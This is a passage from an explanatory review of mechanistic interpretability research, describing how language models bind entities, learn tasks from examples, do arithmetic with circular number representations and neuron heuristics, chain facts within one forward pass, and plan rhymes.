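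Scoring "Mary" above "John" is easier for a model than outputting "Mary", which requires scoring it above every other word. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), GPT-2 small completed only 79.7% of such sentences correctly, perhaps because words like "the" sometimes scored higher than either name. The circuit explains little about why the model outputs a name at all. It also leaves out the MLP layers, although the model can't do the task without the MLP layers that come after the first one.

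### Keeping track of who has what

If a prompt says that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand, the model needs two steps to answer that Bob lives in Bangkok. It has to connect Bob with Thailand rather than France, which researchers call binding, and then recall Thailand's capital from its weights.

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed that the model adds a matching marker, or binding ID, to the activity for both members of a pair:

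$$\text{activity at Bob}=f(\text{Bob})+b_{\text{name}}(2)$$

$$\text{activity at Thailand}=g(\text{Thailand})+b_{\text{country}}(2)$$

The terms $f$ and $g$ represent the person and the country, and the $b$ terms mark them as belonging to pair 2. When the question mentions Bob, the model looks up the country whose marker matches Bob's.

If this is right, swapping the countries' markers should make the model place Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris. Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between the two markers by averaging over 500 samples, then added it to the first country's activity and subtracted it from the second's. In LLaMA 30B, accuracy on the original pairs fell from at least 99% to at most 3%. Swapping the names' markers as well restored accuracy to at least 97%. Random changes of the same size had almost no effect.

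The markers also work across tasks. With three pairs, where chance was 33%, the model was right 80% of the time when the researchers replaced its markers with ones from a task about fruit, and 71% of the time with ones from a task about coloured shapes. The interventions worked better in larger models. However, Feng and Steinhardt found a question-answering task in which the model used a different mechanism.

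Changing the encoded positions of the names or countries barely affected the answers, so the markers aren't simply token positions. But *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) found that models represent the order in which items appear, and that changing this information changes which items they connect. A marker may therefore represent something like "second pair".

This becomes unreliable with longer lists. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) studied lists of up to 20 groups in nine models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. Two prompts illustrate the main experiment. In the first, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Tim loves. In the second, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Ann loves.

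The researchers took the residual stream at the last token of the Ann run, just before the model retrieves the answer, and patched it into the Tim run. The new answer shows what kind of information they had transferred:

- "Jam" means that the information was "the second pair", since Ann came second in her own prompt.
- "Ale" means that it was "the pair with Ann in it".
- "Pie" means that it was a pointer to the word "pie", the correct answer in the Ann run.

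A pointer is useful because attention only looks backwards. In "Tim loves tea", the position of "Tim" can't contain anything about tea, so the model can't work out who loves tea by looking for a name marked with "tea". To check that the pointer wasn't the answer itself, the researchers changed Ann's favourite to "cod", which didn't appear in the Tim prompt. The patched model did not answer "cod", but it did when they patched one layer later, after retrieval.

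In a list of 20 groups, a group's position almost entirely determined Gemma 2 2B's answer when the group was near the beginning or end. In the middle, position explained only about 20% of answers, and the model often chose an item from a neighbouring group. For these middle groups, the model relied more on the word in the question or on a pointer, depending on which member of the group the question asked for.

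Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the three mechanisms in a formula for the score of the item in group $i$:

$$Y_i=w_P\,\mathcal N(i\mid i_P,\sigma^2)+w_L\,\mathbf 1[i=i_L]+w_R\,\mathbf 1[i=i_R]$$

The subscripts $P$, $L$ and $R$ stand for order, the word in the question and the pointer, and $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ are the groups they select. The order term is a bell curve that gives some weight to neighbouring groups and widens in the middle of the list. The other two terms each favour exactly one group. On a scale where 1 means identical probabilities, the formula matched Gemma 2 2B's patched outputs at 0.95, while a version that used only the exact order scored 0.44. The bell curve alone scored between 0.69 and 0.84, so the 0.44 understates how much order matters.

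When the researchers spread 10,000 tokens of filler text among the groups, the order information almost disappeared for the first half of the list, except for the first group. The model also relied less on the word in the question. The researchers suggest this could be why language models often overlook information in the middle of long prompts.

Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*, measured how many pairs 30 open models with up to 12 billion parameters could handle before their recall fell halfway to chance. Excluding one model that couldn't reliably recall a single pair, the limits ranged from 3 to 24, the most the test could measure. The median was 3 for models with training methods from before 2023 and 16 for newer ones. In the older Pythia family, models from 410 million to 12 billion parameters had limits between 3 and 6. A finer test of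 models with up to 3 billion parameters found no clear effect of training methods after accounting for size, so better training may not explain the gap between older and newer models.

These experiments all use facts that stay the same, but facts in a story can change, as when Ann gives her ale to Joe. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) notes that earlier research on mechanisms had studied such changes only in toy models. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (Oh and Demberg, 2026) describes a small group of attention heads in Gemma and Llama models that passes on the updated binding and uses it when a question mentions the item. In Gemma, the binding information appears in both the queries and the keys of these heads, but in Llama it appears mainly in the keys.

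### Learning a task from examples

A prompt can also supply a task. Given "hot: cold, tall: short, old:", a model may answer "young", although nothing in the prompt mentions opposites. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for the attention heads that carry information about the task. They first averaged each head's output over many prompts with correct examples. Then they shuffled the example answers, so that "hot" might come with "short", and replaced one head's output with its average $\bar a$. A head's score was

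$$P(\text{young}\mid\text{shuffled, head replaced})-P(\text{young}\mid\text{shuffled})$$

averaged over many prompts and tasks. For each task, they added up the average outputs of the highest-scoring heads to get a function vector:

$$v_{\text{task}}=\sum_{\text{top heads}}\bar a$$

Todd and colleagues used only ten heads to make the vector for GPT-J. Adding it to the residual stream about a third of the way through the model raised average accuracy on six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5%, even though the prompts contained no examples. In Llama 2 70B, accuracy rose from 8.2% to 83.8%. These figures include only questions that the model got right when it had ten examples, so they measure how much of that ability the vector restores. The vector also worked in ordinary sentences. After "When I think of the word", followed by a word and "it usually means", GPT-J almost never gave an opposite without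 the vector, but did so 67.7% of the time with it.

The function vector had much less effect when the researchers added it in late layers, which suggests that later computation has to carry out the task. One of the six tasks was naming a country's capital. The vector can trigger that task, but it was averaged over many countries, so the fact that Paris is the capital of France still has to come from the weights.

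A function vector is roughly a weighted sum of contributions from the individual examples, according to *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026), and the heads give more weight to examples that identify the task clearly. In a list of plurals, "sheep: sheep" should therefore get little weight, because it fits copying a word just as well as making it plural. But *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) found that some heads lower the score of the right answer, and that a single head can raise that score in one task and lower it in another.

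Induction heads had seemed a natural explanation for learning from examples, since they also use earlier patterns in the prompt. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 families, ranging from 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Few heads ranked in the top 2% on both measures, but heads that scored high on one also tended to score fairly high on the other. Ablating induction heads could therefore impair learning from examples by also removing some function-vector heads.

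Yin and Steinhardt found that in models with more than a billion parameters, ablating induction heads hurt accuracy no more than ablating random heads, as long as the strongest function-vector heads were kept. Ablating function-vector heads while keeping the strongest induction heads still hurt accuracy substantially. Olsson and colleagues had largely measured a different ability, how much a model gains from longer text, and on that measure induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in most of the models.

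Induction heads may still help models develop function-vector heads. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many function-vector heads started out as induction heads, but no heads changed in the other direction. Accuracy on tasks with examples in the prompt also began to rise when induction heads appeared. However, some function-vector heads never behaved like induction heads, and Yin and Steinhardt did not test whether preventing induction heads from forming would stop function-vector heads from developing.

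### Long documents and larger models

Researchers often test a model's recall from long documents by hiding a short passage in a large amount of irrelevant text and asking about it. They also use this test to find retrieval heads, which are attention heads that attend to the hidden passage while the model copies it into the answer (*From Interpretability to Performance*, 2026). Retrieval heads are usually less than 5% of a model's attention heads, according to *DySCO* (2026).

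*Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) treats retrieval heads as related to but distinct from induction heads, because retrieval heads find a passage that answers a question rather than continue a repeated sequence. The difference may be smaller in practice. *HeadMem* (2026) reported that the retrieval heads it identified in Llama and Mistral models mostly behaved like induction heads, finding words from the question in the document and attending to what came next. In Qwen2.5, the retrieval heads attended to the matching words themselves.

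Switching off 16 of these heads lowered Llama's score on 32,000-token documents from 82.5 to 54.4. In Qwen2.5, the score fell from 71.5 to 44.1, while switching off random heads typically left it at about 64. But because the heads match words, they miss evidence that shares no tokens with the question. For example, if the question asks when a doctor quit, they may miss "the physician resigned".

Researchers have tested some of these mechanisms in much larger models than others. The binding results extend to models with 72 billion parameters and the function vector results to 70 billion, while Yin and Steinhardt's comparison stops at 7 billion. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, concludes that induction becomes more complicated in larger models but keeps the same core principle. Wang and colleagues' full circuit is specific to GPT-2 small. They also found a small set of heads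 in GPT-2 medium that directly affected the answer, but some of them attended to neither Mary nor John.

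## How does a model do arithmetic?

To complete the prompt "36+59=", a model has to supply the sum. Arithmetic is a good test of how a model gets an answer because the standard procedure is well known. You add the last digits, carry the 1, then add the tens. A model might follow these steps, but it might also have memorised the answer or learned a method not taught in school.

Researchers have mostly studied arithmetic in small open models that give the answer immediately, as a single token, so their findings concern what a model can do in one forward pass. Today's assistants can also write out the steps or run a calculator program.

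### Where the numbers meet

The two numbers sit at different token positions, so the model has to combine them. Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023), in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, located this step in GPT-J, a 28-layer model from 2021. They copied one layer's output at one position from a run on one question into a run on another question with different numbers, and measured how far the model's probabilities shifted from one answer to the other. The largest effects came from the first MLP layer at the two numbers, and from attention layers 11 to 18 and MLP layers around layer 20 at the end of the prompt.

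This suggests that attention carries the numbers to the last position and that MLP layers combine them there. But the late MLP layers could instead have mattered because they pass the numbers on. To test this, Stolfo and colleagues used pairs of questions with the same answer, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. Patching a component that carries the result should do almost nothing, because it replaces 32 with 32. If the component carries the numbers, patching it should still disturb the calculation, since the model then has a mixture of both questions. The effect of patching the late MLP layers fell sharply, while the effect of patching the attention layers hardly changed.

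The pattern also held in Pythia 2.8B and LLaMA 7B. Pythia showed the strong late MLP effect on questions with three numbers only after the researchers trained it further on such questions, which raised its accuracy to about 40%.

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) found much the same layout in Llama 3 8B. A few attention heads each copied information from one position to the final position. A probe could read the answer only at the final position, starting at layer 16 of 32. None of this explains how the MLP layers compute 95 from 36 and 59.

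### An estimate and a last digit

Lindsey and colleagues used an attribution graph to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku answered "calc: 36+59=", and found parallel paths. In one, features that respond to rough sizes led to a feature for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which led to a feature for sums near 92. In another, features for the last digits led to a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, which led to a feature for sums ending in 5.

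The estimate of 92 is wrong, but close enough to identify the correct sum. Numbers that end in 5 are ten apart, and 95 is the closest one to 92. An estimate that is off by less than five, combined with the correct last digit, always gives the right sum. The method doesn't need a separate carrying step because the estimate is for the whole sum.

The feature for 6 + 9 works like an entry in a memorised addition table. A step like this is necessary because a feature that adds up separate inputs from the two numbers can't recognise a sum directly. If it responded to both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it would also have to respond to at least one of 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, because those two pairs together provide the same total input as the first two, although neither makes 5. Features for particular pairs of digits avoid this problem, and a later feature can combine those for all the pairs whose sums end in 5.

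Claude uses the same table entry, the 6 + 9 feature, outside written sums. The feature was active in a list of astronomical measurements, where an observation had started at minute 6 and earlier ones had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so the next number was likely to be 45. It was also active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume appeared in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced the 6 + 9 feature with the one for 9 + 9, the model predicted 1998. This change shows that addition helped produce the year, even though the model could have memorised the citation.

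A sum can also be an intermediate result. For "(4 + 5) * 3", the features for 4 + 5 pushed the model towards answering "9", but they also combined with features for the form of the expression to help produce the correct answer, 27.

The researchers then asked Claude for 36 + 59 in one word. After it answered correctly, they asked how it had got the result. Claude said it had used the method taught in school, adding 6 and 9 to make 15, carrying the 1, and adding it to 3 and 5. The graph for the one-word answer contained the same estimate and last-digit features as before. Claude's description is a correct way to add, and the part about 6 and 9 resembles what the model did, but the carrying does not match the computation the researchers found.

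Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to how the model learned each skill. It learned to explain sums from texts in which people explain them, but it learned to add because training strengthened whatever computation made correct answers more probable. Its explanation therefore need not describe its computation. This is one sum in one model, and an attribution graph leaves out part of what the model does, but the example still shows that a model's plausible explanation is weak evidence of how it calculated.

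### Adding by rotation

A different account starts from how a model represents numbers. Every number can be placed on a dial according to its last digit, with ten steps of 36 degrees. A number ending in 6 is at 216 degrees and a number ending in 9 is at 324 degrees. Adding the angles gives 540 degrees, which is one full turn plus 180 degrees, the position of 5. Adding angles this way gives the correct last digit without a table of digit pairs.

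Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found such circles in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, using sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The models represented each number on circles with 2, 5, 10 and 100 steps, and also along a straight line. The researchers call the combination a helix and write it as

$$h_a\approx C\left[a,\;\cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\;\sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T}\;\text{ for }T=2,5,10,100\right]$$

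where $h_a$ is the residual stream at the number $a$ and $C$ is a table of fitted weights. For 36 + 59, the circles work out as follows:

| Steps in the circle | Angle of 36 | Angle of 59 | Sum, without full turns | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | The answer is odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | It is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | It ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | Its last two digits are 95 |

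The other circles are useful because neighbouring numbers on the largest one are only 3.6 degrees apart, so a little noise could turn 95 into 94. On the two-step circle, 94 and 95 are on opposite sides.

To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave it a sum with the wrong first number, then replaced the model's activity for that number with the helix formula's approximation of its activity for the right one. At the best layer, this raised the logit of the correct answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they patched in the model's actual activity for the right number. A general-purpose compression to the same nine values raised it by 6.13, and a polynomial by 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no such effect.

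The remaining steps match the layout Stolfo and colleagues found. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, move the two helices to the last position. MLP layers 14 to 18 produce a helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 convert it into the logit of the answer.

Combining two angles requires multiplication, as in the identity

$$\cos(x+y)=\cos x\cos y-\sin x\sin y$$

Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that GPT-J's MLP layers do something like this rotation, but they couldn't isolate the step. The evidence for rotation is therefore indirect, although there is strong evidence that GPT-J represents both the numbers and their sum on circles.

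The idea came from research on much smaller networks. In 2023, Neel Nanda and others worked out how one-layer transformers learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. The transformers' method became known as the Clock algorithm. Other researchers soon found that some small transformers also arrange numbers in circles but add them by a different method, which they named Pizza, so circles alone don't prove that a network uses the Clock. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) studies how the circles arise in an even simpler network. Each neuron ends up specialising in a single frequency, determined by its random weights at the start of training.

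In modular addition, the answers go round in a circle. A model trained on ordinary text uses circles for ordinary sums, which is more surprising, but decimal notation also repeats, since the last digit returns to 0 every ten numbers.

The helix works less well for tasks other than addition and subtraction. When GPT-J had to divide a number by 5 or multiply it by 1.5, the general-purpose compression preserved more of the useful information than the helix did. Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that the model may represent numbers in additional ways for these tasks.

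### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin and colleagues looked at single neurons instead, and concluded that language models do arithmetic by combining many simple rules, a "bag of heuristics", each of which favours some answers over others. In their view, the models neither memorise all the sums nor carry out one coherent algorithm.

One neuron in Llama 3 8B is active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180. On "226 − 68 =", it slightly raises the logits of all the numbers in that range, including the correct answer, 158. Other neurons respond when the first number is even, when the result leaves a certain remainder on division, when the digits follow a pattern or when both numbers are the same. Neurons that respond to only one of the numbers often don't favour particular answers, and seem to supply information to later layers. No single neuron picks out 158, but more neurons raise its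 logit than that of any other number.

To find these neurons, the team patched each one and measured its effect on the answer. The 200 most important neurons in each of the last 16 layers, about 1.5% of the total, were enough to compute the answers when the team mean-ablated the other neurons in those layers. Roughly 45% of the important neurons for each of the four operations were not shared with the other operations. The team counted a neuron as following a rule if the problems that activated it most strongly overlapped by more than 60% with the problems the rule should cover. By this standard, 91% of the important neurons followed at least one rule.

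When the researchers ablated all the neurons for one rule, accuracy on the sums that rule covered fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, and it fell less on other sums. Accuracy fell much further when they instead chose a particular sum and ablated neurons from several rules that applied to it. In Pythia-6.9B, ablating 25 such neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero. This had the same effect in earlier versions of Pythia saved during training, so the rules don't seem to have replaced an earlier method.

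The whole circuit, made of attention heads and MLP layers, had a faithfulness of 0.96 in Llama 3 8B. This score compares the logit of the correct answer with the highest logit of any token. The correct answer can come close to the highest logit without being the top token, so a score of 0.96 doesn't mean that the rules get 96% of sums right. The score also measures whether the circuit contains the right components, not whether the rules describe them fully.

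The rules help explain errors. In a sample of 50 correct and 50 incorrect answers, the neurons together raised the logit of the right answer slightly less when the model was wrong. This was not because fewer rules applied, since more neurons applied to the incorrect answers on average.

Comparing numbers seems to work in a similar way. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", GPT-2 small should continue with a number above 11. In 2023, Michael Hanna and others found that certain MLP neurons together raise the logits of later years and lower those of earlier ones. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* repeated the analysis with transcoder features and got partly different results. One feature promoted years above 60 almost regardless of the starting year, so it could promote 62 even when the starting year was 90. Another was active only for starting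 years from 6 to 14 and promoted numbers from about 10 to 30. A feature like that is useful only when combined with others that cover different ranges.

### Do these accounts conflict?

Nikankin and colleagues argue that the models don't follow a single algorithm, whereas Kantamneni and Tegmark describe one. Both teams examined GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, so differences between models can't explain the disagreement. But a neuron that is active whenever the answer ends in 5 fits both descriptions, because it follows a narrow rule and also marks one point on the ten-step circle.

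Kantamneni and Tegmark found some evidence that the neurons in GPT-J can be described in this way. When they kept only the 1% of neurons with the largest estimated effects, the model still completed 80% of the sums. They then replaced the inputs to these neurons with formulas made of a few waves and straight lines, using the same periods as the circles. This preserved roughly three-quarters of the performance. In April 2026, *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* still described a unified understanding of arithmetic in language models as an open problem.

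The best evidence for a connection came a month later in *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026), which examined neurons and circles together in Llama 3.1 8B. When asked, for example, which month comes six months after August, the model added 6 and 8 as ordinary numbers to get 14, and only later converted 14 into February. It did this even though it represents months on a circle of twelve and could have found the answer by moving six steps around it.

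The researchers showed this by patching. When they moved the relevant activity from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model answered "February". When they moved activity from the August question into an unrelated sum, the model completed the sum with 14 (or occasionally 114). Some wrong answers came after a correct sum. When the model got "twenty months after October" wrong, patching could reveal that it had correctly reached 30 but failed to turn that into a month.

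Most of the adding took place in the MLP at layer 18, where the team found 28 important neurons, about 0.2% of the layer. Ablating them reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%. When the team kept these 28 and ablated the rest of the layer, accuracy was still 86%.

Individually, the neurons look like heuristics. One is active when the sum is odd, and another when both numbers are even. But they fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and each group writes to the circle with the same period. Each neuron's output is like an arrow on that circle, longer when the neuron is more active, and the arrows in a group add up to one that points to the right answer. Ablating only the two neurons for odd and even sums made the model give more probability to neighbouring numbers, as one would expect if the circle with period 2 helps the model distinguish 95 from 94.

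These neurons may also help with the multiplication that Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't find. An MLP neuron in Llama multiplies two readings of the residual stream. In questions about the time of day, one neuron's first reading was high when the starting hour was a multiple of five, and its second was high when the number of hours to add was one more than a multiple of five. In questions about months, days or hours, about 17 of the 28 neurons had each reading respond to a different input. None did so in ordinary sums, where both readings responded to both numbers. GPT-J's neurons don't multiply two readings, so GPT-J must produce the sum in some other way.

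For addition, the rules and the circles seem to be largely the same process described at different levels. "Bag" is a misleading word for the neurons in layer 18, because each group jointly represents an angle. The two paths in Claude also fit this account, since the last-digit path has the same function as the ten-step circle, and the estimate has the same function as the larger circles and the straight line. But this comparison rests on a resemblance between different models rather than a test on Claude.

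The match is incomplete. Most of the drop from 95% to 86% came from sums of two large numbers, so the set of 28 neurons probably omits some with longer periods. The researchers also had to make the signal in the circles ten times stronger than normal to steer the model to a chosen answer, which suggests that later layers use other information too. Nikankin and colleagues regard the circles as only part of the mechanism. Their rules also cover multiplication and division, for which the evidence for circles is much weaker.

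Longer numbers raise another difficulty. These experiments used numbers that fit in a single token, but Gemma 2 9B, for example, receives each digit as a separate token. A model that writes 95 digit by digit has to write the 9 first, although the 9 depends on the carry from 6 + 9. For sums of several long numbers, *The Shape of Addition* (2026) describes each digit of the answer in terms of the sum of its column, $r_p$, and the carry from the column to its right, $c_p$. The correct digit is

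$$s_p=(r_p+c_p)\bmod 10$$

A ten-step circle could do the addition in this formula, but the model must also compute $c_p$ before writing any of the digits to the right.

### Sums in words and code

Models often solve a sum in one form and fail when the same sum appears in another. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, looked for the cause in Llama 3 8B and two smaller Llama 3.2 models. They identified the important neurons separately for plain sums, Python code and word problems, and found a group common to all three. The overlap was greatest among the 50 to 100 most important neurons per layer, while less important neurons were more specific to one format.

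The team then took cases where a model solved a sum in one format but failed in another, and copied the activity of the shared neurons from the successful run into the failed one. For addition and subtraction, this corrected more than 97% of the errors. Naganna and colleagues conclude that the failures come from the state of a shared circuit rather than from separate circuits. The experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion, because they copied activity from layers where the answer was already becoming readable, and may have copied the answer with it. The result still shows that the same late neurons can produce the answer in any of the formats.

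Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, asked whether arithmetic also shares circuits with language. The question comes from neuroscience research on people who can still calculate despite severely impaired grammar. The researchers studied three Qwen3 models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B on ten tasks. For each task, they selected the 2.5% of connections with the largest estimated effects, then tested how well that circuit performed the other tasks.

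The circuit the model used depended more on the task than on the symbols it read. Arithmetic circuits were generally poor at grammar tasks, such as choosing "are" after "The keys on the cabinet", and grammar circuits were poor at arithmetic. The model used similar circuits for arithmetic with digits and with number words, but different circuits for calculating "2 * 1 + 3" and for spelling it out in words.

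The circuit for choosing which part of an expression to calculate first was also distinct from the circuit for calculating the result. If models worked through "6 + 2 * 5" as people do, calculating the result should include choosing what to calculate first. Kisako and colleagues suggest that models may instead handle several terms at once, perhaps with heuristics, but they didn't test this.

The separation between arithmetic and language persisted across circuit sizes, but it isn't absolute. In Llama, the circuit for spelling out an expression could also calculate reasonably well, possibly because circuits were fixed at 2.5% of the model's connections, which included some that spelling didn't need. Two circuits with little overlap may also depend on the same few important connections. The study used only one method of finding circuits and mainly examined the first token of each answer, so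 its findings apply more to how a model begins a calculation than to how it completes a long one.

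## How does a model combine several steps before writing anything?

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model could first identify the state as Texas and then find the capital of Texas, all within one forward pass. It could also have learned a direct link between Dallas and Austin, which presumably appear together in many texts. Both routes give the right answer, so researchers have to look inside the model to tell which one it used.

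### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey and colleagues found both routes in the attribution graph for this prompt. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activated features that promote the names of capitals in general. The Texas and capital features together promoted "Austin". Another path ran from the Dallas features to "Austin" without passing through Texas.

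The researchers then suppressed each group of features in the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the ones that promote capitals, and the model named the capitals of other states. When they suppressed the features that promote capitals, the model completed the sentence with something that wasn't a capital.

To test the Texas step, researchers ran the prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and noted which features represented California. They then went back to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones. The model answered "Sacramento", although the prompt still contained "Dallas". A direct link from Dallas to Austin can't explain that answer, so the model must be able to find a capital from its internal representation of the state. The test doesn't show how much the direct link contributes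 without this intervention.

Arora and colleagues repeated the study with neurons instead of learned features, using 50 questions about state capitals and a different model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. For the Dallas question, their method picked out 257 neurons. They selected 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, for "capital", "state", Dallas, Texas, naming a capital and "Austin". The labels are approximate, since one of the two Dallas neurons responds mainly to Houston. Strengthening or weakening a group changed the model's answer as expected, except for "state", which had no effect on the top answer.

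The team could make the model answer with the state instead of the capital on most of the 50 questions by adjusting just one neuron in the group for naming a capital. On the Dallas question, the model would then say "Texas", the intermediate result it normally doesn't state.

State capitals may be an easy case. Yang, Kassner and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, used questions such as which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model could guess "United States" just because she is American, so they left out questions whose starting point and answer might have appeared together in the training text. On the rest, the best models combined the facts correctly 80% of the time when the intermediate result was a country, but only 5% of the time when it was a year.

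Using invented facts is a stricter way to rule out shortcuts. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), researchers trained Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on made-up facts and asked questions that required combining two facts. The models failed when both facts were made up, but could succeed when one was made up and the other was real. So a model can know two facts and still be unable to combine them without writing out the first.

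### When the first step finishes too late

Much of the computation for recalling a single fact happens in a model's early and middle layers. To combine two facts, the model has to do two similar lookups, and the second can't start until the first has produced a result. Biran, Gottesman and colleagues investigated in *Hopping Too Late* (2024) whether models run out of suitable layers for the second lookup.

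The researchers built a set of 82,020 questions such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the intermediate result is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. For each model, they removed questions with obvious shortcuts, such as those where the model still said "Yoko Ono" when the prompt was just "The spouse of Imagine is". To find out when each name appeared inside the model, they used Patchscopes, which copies the residual stream from one position into a second prompt designed to make the model describe what the copied activity represents.

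When Llama 3 8B answered correctly, the intermediate name first became readable around layer 9 of 32 on average, at the position of "Imagine". The answer became readable around layer 14, at the end of the prompt. When the model knew both facts separately but failed to combine them, the averages were about layers 12 and 17.

If the second lookup starts too late, the layers that could have completed it may already have run. Biran and colleagues tested this by copying activity from a later layer into an earlier one at the same position, then letting the model continue. This "back-patching" gives the model a second pass through some of its layers without adding any information. In six models with about 7 to 70 billion parameters, it corrected 32% to 66% of the failures, depending on the model and the position.

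These percentages are generous because a failure counted as corrected if any pair of layers worked, and a 32-layer model has about 500 pairs. The delay also didn't appear in every model. In Llama 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B, the intermediate name became readable slightly earlier in the failures than in the successes. Still, a model that lacked the necessary facts would gain little from running the same layers again, so the timing of the steps probably causes some failures.

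On longer questions, the steps don't always appear in order. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied questions with two to four steps in GPT-J and Llama 3 8B. On four-step questions that Llama answered correctly, the final answer became readable at the end of the prompt at layer 4.2 on average. The first intermediate result became readable later, at layer 5.6, at the position of the name the question started from. They did not find this reversal on two-step questions.

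Liu and colleagues propose that early layers retrieve a lot of information related to the question, sometimes including the answer, and that attention in later layers selects from it. The early answer may come from a direct association, like the one between Dallas and Austin. They found that these early answers had more influence in the weaker model and on questions with more steps. These results are compatible with the Texas experiment, since a model can use both a direct association and an intermediate result on the same question. But they make it unlikely that models generally answer long questions by completing one step after another in successive layers.

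### How many steps fit into a forward pass?

Steps are hard to count in questions about real facts, because a model may already know some of the combinations of facts. *The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) instead used Bachmann and Nagarajan's maps, in which separate paths lead out from a centre. The model had to immediately name the first point on the path to the goal, so it had to trace the path internally. Longer paths required more steps.

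Bachmann and Nagarajan had reported complete failure, but Xu and colleagues found that even a transformer with 1.6 million parameters could learn to handle three steps. Qwen2.5-7B, which is thousands of times larger, also reached only three after further training on the task. GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B reached five. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, from March 2026, reached seven with examples in the prompt and its written reasoning switched off. The researchers couldn't train GPT-5.4 on the task, so it might be capable of more. To count as reaching a given number of steps, a model only had to do detectably better than guessing for at least one number of paths.

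Some models could carry out more steps than they could learn directly. No model trained on maps with six, seven or eight steps did better than guessing, but some models trained on shorter maps could handle as many as eight. As with Bachmann and Nagarajan's models, training gave no credit for partial progress. In earlier research, small transformers trained on a mix of short and long paths learned to handle at least 15 steps. When Xu and colleagues trained models to write out each step, the models solved 20-step maps after only 20 updates to their weights. A limit of five or seven steps therefore seems to depend more on how hard the method is to discover than on what a transformer can compute.

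Newer models have also become better at combining real facts before writing anything. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from late 2025, could answer many two-step questions and some three-step ones, but was close to chance on four-step ones. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has since improved considerably on the company's previous model, though it still fails on some of the harder questions. These questions require recalling facts as well as chaining them, so their steps aren't comparable with steps on a map.

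Current models can also benefit from text that contains no reasoning. *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.5 had to answer fairly easy competition maths problems immediately. Its accuracy rose from 45% to 51% when the prompt included filler such as "1 2 3" before the answer. Models released before 2024 had not benefited from filler. The filler gives the model more positions at which to compute, which may let it do more work in parallel. The longest possible chain of steps stays the same length, because each layer can use only what earlier layers have produced.

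### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

Claude 3.5 Haiku plans rhymes by preparing for a word it will write later. In the poem that Lindsey and colleagues examined most closely, the model was given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". At the line break, the sound of "grab it" activated features for both "rabbit" and "habit".

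These features affected both the rhyme and the words leading up to it. The "rabbit" features helped produce "like" by activating features for comparisons. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model chose a different lead-in that suited "habit". Suppressing the "rabbit" and "habit" features while adding a feature for "green" changed the last word only when they did it at the line break.

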